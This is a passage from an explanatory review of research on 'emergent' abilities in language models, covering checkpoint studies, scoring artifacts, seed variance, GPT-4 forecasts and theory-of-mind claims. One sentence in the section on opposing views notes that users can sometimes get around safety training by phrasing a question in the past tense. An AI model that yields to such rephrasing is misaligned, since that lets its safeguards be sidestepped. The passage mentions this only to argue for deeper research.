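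The first two rows cover cases where the model's identity hardly matters. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the model. Michaelov and colleagues also accept the use of closed models as a benchmark for open ones to aim for, and in studies of how AI products affect their users. For example, a study of whether chatbots mislead the public should test the chatbots that the public uses.

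An obvious objection is that the most interesting abilities may exist only in closed models. Michaelov and colleagues reply that readers should not take claims of superior performance at face value unless the researchers have dealt with these problems, so reported performance alone is generally a poor reason to choose a closed model. This is reasonable advice for choosing a model to study language with, but it is less helpful for checking a particular company's claim, which requires testing that company's model.

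They are also somewhat too strict about measurement. In the prime number dispute, two groups tested the same closed snapshots, and the second found a serious flaw in the first group's questions. That is a useful check, even though the findings apply only to versions that are no longer available.

### Training data and checkpoints

Researchers need a model's training data, not just its weights, to find out where an ability came from. They can search the data for test questions and for examples of the skill.

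In *data attribution*, researchers go further and try to identify which examples were most responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often mix up two versions of this question. The first is how the model would have turned out if someone had shuffled the data and trained it again. The second is how much each example influenced this particular model, given the order in which it saw them. The answers can differ because data has more influence when it comes late in training.

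Researchers can use checkpoints to find when during training an ability appeared. Pythia's data order is fixed, so they can also tell which data a model had been trained on by then.

Okada and colleagues used 38 of the 154 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to track how it learned one fact during training. They prompted the model with "The capital of Japan is the city of" and recorded the probability of "Tokyo". The probability stayed near zero until about step 1,000, and "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000. Between steps 12,000 and 56,000, "Tokyo" was usually not the top prediction, and its probability fell to 3.0% at step 32,000. It was the top prediction again at the end of training, at step 143,000, with a probability of 8.2%, but it ranked first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints.

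Someone who tested only the finished model would see that it knew the fact, but not that it had learned it, lost it and relearned it during training. Okada and colleagues ran a similar test with "Paris" as the answer on models of 14, 70 and 160 million parameters. Only the largest learned the answer, and the probability it gave to "Paris" later declined. Whether a comparison between sizes finds the fact in the largest model could therefore depend on when during training someone tests it.

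These are single prompts, and a model that gives its best answer a probability of 8% has learned the fact only weakly. Broader studies have found more regular patterns. *How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) describes work by Tyler Chang and others on models of about 124 million parameters. They compared each checkpoint with much simpler models that predict a word by counting how often it has followed the previous few words. The language models' predictions first resembled those of a model based only on how common each word is. They then came closest to those of models based on two words, then three, four and five. Other researchers have since seen this progression in models of various sizes trained on different texts.

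Researchers can also use checkpoints to link an ability to a mechanism. Trott and Pamela Rivière studied how Pythia models learn to tell apart the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models started to do this at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. At the same point in training, certain *attention heads* in the smallest model, which let it use information from earlier words, began to focus on the word that indicates the meaning ("marinated" or "friendly").

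That could have been a coincidence, so Trott and Rivière disabled those heads at every checkpoint. Early in training this made no difference, because the model had not yet developed the ability. Later it hurt performance more than disabling random heads did. It didn't remove the ability completely, particularly in larger models, where other heads seemed to do similar work. With only the finished model, they could not have shown that the mechanism and the ability developed at the same time.

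### Repeated training runs

A model's training depends partly on chance. A *random seed* is a number that determines the random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so training the same design again with a new seed produces a slightly different model. With only one run, researchers can't tell whether a finding holds for the design and data in general or only for that run.

The PolyPythia suite repeats Pythia's training from different starting parameters. Trott describes a 2025 study by Fehlauer and others that compared these runs at each checkpoint. At first all the models had learned almost nothing. Their predictions then quickly became similar, diverged, and slowly became similar again. This second convergence was weaker or slower in small models. In his own work on English grammar, Trott also found that runs of larger models resembled one another more.

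This suggests that a single run of a larger model may be a better guide to other runs, at least for average predictions. The same conclusion doesn't follow for every ability, because chance can matter a great deal when a model is close to acquiring one.

Repeated runs also show how detailed an explanation should be. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Curt Tigges and others, which found that general mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual neurons involved changed. Rivière and Trott found that the layers containing the most important heads varied between seeds. A claim that a specific neuron detects a certain kind of word may therefore hold for only one model.

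Anyone who can repeat training can change the data as well as the seed. Marosi and Antal changed the data by training chess models on games without checks. But the cost of training rises quickly with model size, so nearly all evidence of this kind comes from small models.

### The case for studying training

Stella Biderman, who led the Pythia project, and her colleagues argue that a science of AI must study how models develop. Most researchers ask why a finished model gave a certain answer, and the group wants them to ask why the model developed that behaviour. An account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces, whereas findings from one finished model may not generalise.

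One example is neurons that respond to a single category of image. Researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how image classifiers work, but later experiments showed that they harmed performance, and a 2023 study found that they were left over from early training. Someone looking only at the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of it.

They also want researchers to make predictions before training starts. Darwin saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with an equally long tongue existed. The moth was found more than four decades later. AI developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of computing used to train it, but predicting particular abilities is much harder.

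Research on memorisation has come closest to this ideal. The Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with better methods did. In another study, partly trained checkpoints of a large model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the large model would finally memorise. This is a serious problem for outsiders who study a company's small models to learn about its large one, because the company keeps the more useful checkpoints private.

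Biderman and colleagues respond to four opposing views. The first is that AI doesn't need a deeper theory, since engineers keep making better systems by experimenting, running benchmarks and fixing faults afterwards. Biderman and colleagues accept that this has worked, but say that engineers who rely on it can't anticipate failures, and that what works at one model size is a poor guide to what will work at the next. Whether this approach is enough depends on the question. Testing a finished model can show whether it can write a working program, but not where the skill came from or whether it arrived suddenly.

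Sceptics also argue that neural networks are too complicated, or their training too random, for any useful theory. Biderman and colleagues expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited in scope, and point out that genetics and thermodynamics deal successfully with random processes. The results on loss and memorisation partly support this view, because they show that some properties of a model are predictable, but they don't show that its most interesting abilities are.

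A newer suggestion is to let AI systems do the research, even if people can't follow the results. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses making better models with understanding them. Their objection holds against research that produces only better models, but is much weaker when an AI system produces a theory that people can read and test.

The last view comes from people who work on AI safety, who prefer to reduce harm now with fine-tuning and filters because companies are already releasing powerful models. Biderman and colleagues agree that such measures are often necessary, but blame many recurring failures on the habit of patching finished models. For example, users can sometimes get around safety training just by asking a question in the past tense. Biderman and colleagues want research on training to supplement the patches.

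### Meanings of emergence and levels of access

The table below shows what researchers can establish at each level of access for each meaning of "emergent" from the previous section. Each column includes the access in the columns to its left, and the last also includes runs with altered data. Researchers can give an existence proof at every level. The table leaves out the forecasts and company records that some of these meanings also require.

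| Meaning of "emergent" | Chat window or API | API with probabilities | Weights | Weights, data and checkpoints | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pretraining data | No | No | No | Can find relevant examples | Can show whether the ability weakens without them |
| No training data for it | No | No | No | Can refute the claim by finding examples, but seldom confirm it | Can confirm it for narrow skills in small models |
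| Developers unaware of it | No | No | No | Can refute the claim if the developers chose data to teach the skill | Nothing further |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Weak evidence, since companies rarely disclose sizes | Can reveal partial ability in small models | Good evidence if the models differ only in size | Can confirm that the models had the same training | Can show whether the difference is larger than chance variation |
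| Sharp and unpredictable | Weak evidence of sharpness | Can expose jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring | Can trace the change across sizes | Can trace the change during training | Can show whether the timing varies by chance |
| New internal organisation | No | No | Can find it in the finished model and test what it does | Can show when it formed | Can show whether it forms every time |

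## Sudden gains with scale

The best-known evidence for emergence with scale is in Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, which is mainly a survey. They took results from earlier papers and measured training computation in *FLOPs*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

The table lists the main model families in the paper. The last column shows which ones outsiders could query in early 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo set out to test the claims (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023).

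| Model family | Developer | Sizes compared, in parameters | Could outsiders query it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Eight, from 125 million to 175 billion | Yes, four sizes through an API |
| LaMDA | Google | Thirteen, from 2.1 million to 137 billion | No, but its BIG-Bench outputs were public |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion, 280 billion | No |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion, 70 billion | No |
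| PaLM | Google | 8 billion, 62 billion, 540 billion | No |
| Unnamed model | Anthropic | 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion, 52 billion | No |

### What jumped

Most of the tests used *few-shot prompting*, which gives the model a few solved examples before the real question. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size up to 6.7 billion parameters and much better at 13 billion. LaMDA's score jumped at about 68 billion. Scores also jumped on other tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

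MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, such as history and law. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on it, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some prompting techniques also helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering was no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

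Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks and counted 67 as emergent. Of those, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and the other 42 only with PaLM.

A claim that an ability was unpredictable needs evidence of a failed forecast, and one case comes close to providing it. In the Word in Context test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. But PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

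Large gaps between model sizes weaken the evidence that abilities appear suddenly. DeepMind had no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the 280-billion-parameter model took about 43 times as much computation to train as the 7.1-billion-parameter one. Rogers and Luccioni expected models of intermediate sizes to show a smooth transition.

The model families also differed in more than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite being bigger and trained with more computation. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM might have had better training data or a better architecture, but said that testing every difference would cost too much. Outsiders could not test any of these differences because they had neither the models nor the data.

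### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They started from the *scaling laws*, regularities in how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computation. If the loss per token follows the power law (*N*/*c*)ᵅ, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, then the probability of the right token is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ), because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

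Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long and the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability *p*ᴸ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not independent, but the approximation is good enough to show the effect. The table gives the results for a five-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
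|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 20% to 50% removes 1.5 mistakes from the average five-token answer, and so does raising it from 50% to 80%. But the first improvement adds only 3 percentage points to the share of answers that are entirely correct, while the second adds 30. On a graph of that share, the model seems to learn nothing for a long time and then learn quickly.

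Small tests make this worse. A model that gets 0.03% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 97% of the time. A researcher could easily conclude that it lacks the ability, even though a test with many thousands of questions would show that it sometimes succeeds.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. If there are two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues preferred the *Brier score*, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer. Here the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

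### Testing the argument with limited access

Anyone with access to the models could check this explanation's predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues used the GPT-3 family because OpenAI let the public query it. They had the four available sizes multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers as right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly instead.

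"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports results for GPT-3 models on a larger set of generated arithmetic questions. Even the smallest model did better than chance under right-or-wrong scoring, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *p*ᴸ, where *p* is the chance of getting each token right and *L* is the number of tokens in the answer. This is good evidence that the arithmetic jumps in GPT-3 came largely from the scoring and the small tests.

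They could not repeat the experiment on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they used published BIG-Bench results. For each combination of task, scoring method and model family, they divided the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. A high value means most of the improvement came in one or a few large steps. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods. In a separate list of jumps Wei had identified by hand, more than 92% appeared under two methods, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the answer.

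The 92% figure would mean little if most tasks used those two methods anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues could test LaMDA more directly because BIG-Bench had published that model family's outputs. They used the Brier score to rescore multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared.

They also created artificial jumps in small image-processing networks they trained themselves. In one case, the networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Nobody had reported such an ability before, and anyone could create it by picking the right cut-off.

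Schaeffer and colleagues said that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, but they did not conclude that language models cannot have such abilities. They complained that private models and outputs can hold back science. They also warned that with so many combinations of tasks, scoring methods and model families, some would show a jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though the figures they give multiply to roughly 88,000.

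### Is partial credit the right measure?

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their original paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's score jumped, they found that the loss on the right answers had been improving even while the score was flat. But on three tasks where the model had to write an answer, scores that gave partial credit also jumped, at about the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues object that some of these scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases, are far from smooth. In their simulations, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

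In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under a different score but argued that they can still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is much use. Wei also pointed out that on one task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a clear kink.

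This is a good reply if the question is when a model becomes useful. A program that fails on one line may be as useless as one that fails on ten, and a company can truthfully report that its new model is the first to write working programs. But that first success isn't evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model. In the five-token example, the model improves by the same amount per token at each step, yet a user finds it useless at first and quite useful later.

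Wei agreed that a smooth score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the all-or-nothing one, but hadn't seen much evidence that this was possible. Wei's analysis of the loss on the six tasks had not shown where the jumps would occur. The objection had so far explained some jumps only after they were observed.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Fine-tuning every model on similar practice questions before testing can also shift the point at which an ability appears. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 open models this way. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all were *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

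"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" defines *training on the test task* as using knowledge of a test when training a model. For example, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from contamination because the model need not see the actual test questions, and the paper does not consider it cheating. In one clear case, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included part of the training set for GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on that test, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5.

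Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. With the same pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

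To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice material and leaving the others alone. This produced differences of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which almost disappeared when both groups were given further practice.

Practice also lowered the apparent threshold for MMLU. Without practice, the older models began to score above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold was about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 23 times lower and close to the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A line relating scores to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation between models before practice and 95% afterwards.

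This suggests the smaller models had been failing partly because they didn't know how to answer multiple-choice questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it, without showing the options as a list, performance improved more smoothly with size. The Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, so Schaeffer and colleagues' remedy doesn't work on every test.

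The experiment doesn't prove that the small models already had the ability, because they may have learned it during fine-tuning. But if a modest amount of fine-tuning can lower a threshold 23-fold, the original threshold reflects the models' preparation as much as their size. Outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models without the weights. They also need to know how much text the developer trained each model on to estimate the computation.

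### Luck in training

Graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run at each size. Researchers who repeat the runs with different random seeds sometimes get very different graphs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent breakthroughs happen because a model of a given size either learns a skill or fails to, partly by luck, and larger models are more likely to succeed.

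Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs doing well and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. With only one model per size, the results could have shown either a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seeds.

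The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a smooth measure based on the loss, so the jumps were not just a result of the scoring. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Those with only one layer never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

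Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team started with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

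When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero on MMLU because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model already did so in every run at 10%. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU and was statistically significant, but it did not appear in the loss on ordinary text.

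This experiment only partly substitutes for repeated pretraining, because the runs shared most of their starting weights and the groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. The addition experiment is cleaner, but its models are tiny. Together, the experiments show that luck can produce a breakthrough on a graph. Nobody has shown that luck produced the breakthroughs in the 2022 paper, because that would require training GPT-3 or PaLM repeatedly.

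Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used repeated training runs from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and checkpoints throughout training. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this, but some runs of smaller models never did. In the runs that learned it, the ability appeared abruptly and at different times, though larger models generally acquired it earlier.

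Baherwani and colleagues also found a likely cause. At about the moment a model learned the task, some of its attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier numbers. The researchers copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the previous checkpoint, which had not yet learned the task, and this recovered most of the missing performance. They got similar results on three other simple tasks.

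These tasks were narrow, however, and the researchers mainly tested each one with a single prompt. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and their developers don't release the checkpoints needed to look for the same pattern.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes two successful forecasts. In the first, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted the curve *aC*ᵇ + *c* to their losses. Here *C* is the amount of computation and *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

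The second forecast was of an actual ability, writing short Python functions that work, which the HumanEval benchmark tests. OpenAI used models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would succeed, and recorded the predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI says the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

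The method used the average logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero. OpenAI therefore considered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The small models already had a little of the ability needed for these problems, and OpenAI predicted how fast it would grow, so the method did not test whether OpenAI could foresee an ability that small models lacked.

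To check the HumanEval forecast, outsiders would need:

- a dated copy of all the forecasts that OpenAI made, including any that failed;
- the success rates of the smaller models and the computation used to train them, to fit the curve again;
- the rules for excluding and grouping problems, and evidence that OpenAI set them before seeing GPT-4's results;
- access to the same version of GPT-4, to measure its success rate.

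The report provides none of these in full. Its graphs give computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much any of the models used. There is little reason to doubt the loss forecast, since other researchers have found similar curves for many models. The HumanEval result is plausible too, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

Wei contrasted these forecasts with abilities that nobody could predict even from models with half the computation. Rogers and Luccioni replied that the comparison was unfair because OpenAI knew in advance which tests it wanted to predict and designed its training to scale predictably, whereas Wei and colleagues examined BIG-Bench results that nobody had planned to forecast. Any forecast needs a target, but success on a chosen programming test is little evidence that a company can foresee abilities it hasn't thought to measure.

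OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was wise without being misled by how it turned out. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well. Wei considered this a great example of emergence and doubted that scoring the task differently would make the change look smooth.

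Chance differences between training runs can also produce a dip. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell over part of the size range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better. Finding out whether this happened with Hindsight Neglect would take repeated training runs of OpenAI's models at each size.

### Newer methods of prediction

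Researchers have since made progress on the problem Wei raised, predicting an all-or-nothing score from a smoother measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that this is difficult for multiple-choice tests because a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer 30% chooses correctly if the other 70% is split evenly among three wrong answers, but not if one of them gets 50%. To forecast the score, researchers have to predict how all of these probabilities will change with scale.

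*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), from Stanford University, is the most direct answer to Wei's challenge so far. The method adds hints to the test questions, so that even weak models get some of them right, and measures how accuracy changes with the amount of help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, it forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more computation to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard method fitted to the same small models forecast a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs hardly helped. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, AIME and HLE, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

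The method goes further than OpenAI's HumanEval forecast because it works when small models score close to zero without help. This suggests that some abilities look unpredictable only because ordinary tests can't detect their early stages.

Other methods get more information from each answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's worked solution and measure how well it predicts each step. A model may assign high probability to many of the steps before it can solve the whole problem. They used early checkpoints to forecast accuracy after up to 18 times more training computation, and their errors were roughly half those of existing methods.

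*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast task accuracy, using accuracy records and token-level losses from open models' checkpoints. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. It also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data.

Performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nicholas Lourie and others, finding that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks gave reliable forecasts. Post-training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar amounts of pretraining computation can differ greatly because post-training brings out different abilities.

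All three forecasting methods also need someone to choose a test first, so Rogers and Luccioni's objection still applies to abilities that nobody has thought of testing. Outsiders would find it hard to use these methods on a commercial model, because they would need the company's smaller models or early checkpoints.

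## Abilities a model was never trained for

A good forecast can show that an ability was predictable, but not where the ability came from. Companies, journalists and some researchers have claimed that models can do things nobody trained them to do. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can establish this for a closed model. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An ability is untrained only if nothing in the training data could have served as a basis for it.
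2. Outsiders can't examine the training data of a closed model.
3. Outsiders therefore can't establish that any of its abilities is untrained.

### The undisclosed-data argument

The first premise depends on what counts as a basis. A copy of the test question or a close variant plainly does, but related material is a harder case. For example, Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a good deal about answering checks from games that contained no checks.

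*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) argues that language models solve tasks by extrapolating from their training data, and that the prompt directs them to the relevant part of it. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, because each earlier sum is one too high. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model isn't just repeating common text, but it still relies on having learned ordinary addition.

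On this view, an ability can go well beyond the training data and still have a basis in it, so very few abilities would be untrained in Rogers and Luccioni's sense. A claim that an ability is untrained is easier to test if researchers specify whether the training data lacked only the test questions, all similar questions or all material on the subject.

The second premise is largely true. Companies do disclose some facts about their training data, and one fact can be enough to refute a claim that an ability is untrained. For instance, OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included part of BIG-Bench. But a partial disclosure can't confirm such a claim, because the relevant material could be in the data the company kept private.

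Rogers and Luccioni doubt that even open data would settle whether a model was trained for an ability, because nobody has a good general way to measure how similar a test question is to trillions of words of training text. This is difficult even on a small scale. They cite a 2021 study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, which found that about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets.

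Writing new questions doesn't remove the problem, since a new question can closely resemble an old one. Some test questions may also have reached OpenAI directly. Until spring 2023, the company could by default train on what people sent through its API, and thousands of researchers had used the API to try out their trickiest questions.

Rogers and Luccioni concluded in 2024 that there was no evidence that any language model had an untrained ability in the strict sense. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that models learned every ability from their training data. But training is known to produce abilities, so it is reasonable to assume that a model learned an ability from its data until someone rules that out.

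### Theory of mind in GPT-4

*Theory of mind* is the ability to recognise that other people have their own beliefs, wishes and feelings. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Young children often say she will look in the box.

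In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief stories for the study, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

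In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They wrote new questions, checked them against public web pages and tried variations. They concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced level of theory of mind". Shapira, Levy and colleagues object in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) that this conclusion was based on only ten examples.

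Two groups soon reported much weaker results. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues tested GPT-3 in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) and added results for GPT-4 at the end of March 2023. They used ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which people move objects while others are present or absent. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of the questions about people's beliefs, while guessing between the two possible locations would give 50%.

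Shapira and colleagues altered Kosinski's stories, using an idea from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In one version the containers are transparent, so the character can see where the object is. In another the object is on top of a container instead of inside it. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects and 0% on both altered versions. The older model text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% on the stories with transparent containers and 71.4% on those with the object on top.

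The set had only 73 questions of this type, divided among several versions, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But a model that guessed would have been right about half the time, so the scores of zero show that GPT-4 was consistently answering as if the character held a false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is because models have few stories to learn from in which someone looks for an object where they can see it. They think people rarely write such stories because they are dull.

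These results are good evidence that GPT-4's ability was narrower than Bubeck and colleagues claimed. They don't prove that the original questions were contaminated. The later tests used different questions and a later version of GPT-4, and a model can fail an altered question because the wording is confusing. But the results do undermine the argument that a model has a general ability if it succeeds on new questions.

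Showing that a model was never trained for the ability is even harder. Psychologists have used false-belief tests since 1983, and many textbooks and websites describe them. Shapira and colleagues called claims of emergence here "unfounded" and "unfalsifiable without access to the LLMs' training data". They pointed out that models could have learned from related datasets, descriptions of the tests or conversations with users. Sap and colleagues also warned about contamination in another of their tests, SocialIQA, whose questions were part of BIG-Bench. GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQA.

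The dispute continued with later models. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that the model came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often did not match its judgements of what they believed or wanted.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 versions of 12 stories in which an object is moved and a character may or may not see it happen. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the object's two possible locations. Only 14 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy generally rose with model size, by about 8 percentage points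 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

Trott and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the models' sizes and could read the probabilities they assigned. An earlier study with the same stories had used only text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Most of the 41 models were small and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results can't show what GPT-4 could do. The stories were new when the earlier study appeared in 2023, but some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

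With access to the weights, researchers can also look for the mechanism behind a model's answers. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They found attention heads that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same heads responded when the representation was an outdated photograph rather than a belief. This makes it less likely that the model had only memorised the outlines of familiar stories, though the model may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

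Researchers can't tell from the mechanism how the model learned it. But one of the best-performing models in Trott and colleagues' study was OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so researchers could at least begin to look for the source in that data.

### Google and Bengali

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI system had taught itself Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said on the programme that the system could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

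Google had published a description of PaLM, the model in question, a year earlier. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that this description listed Bengali among the training languages. Bengali made up about 0.026% of the 780 billion training tokens, or about 200 million, enough text to fill hundreds of books.

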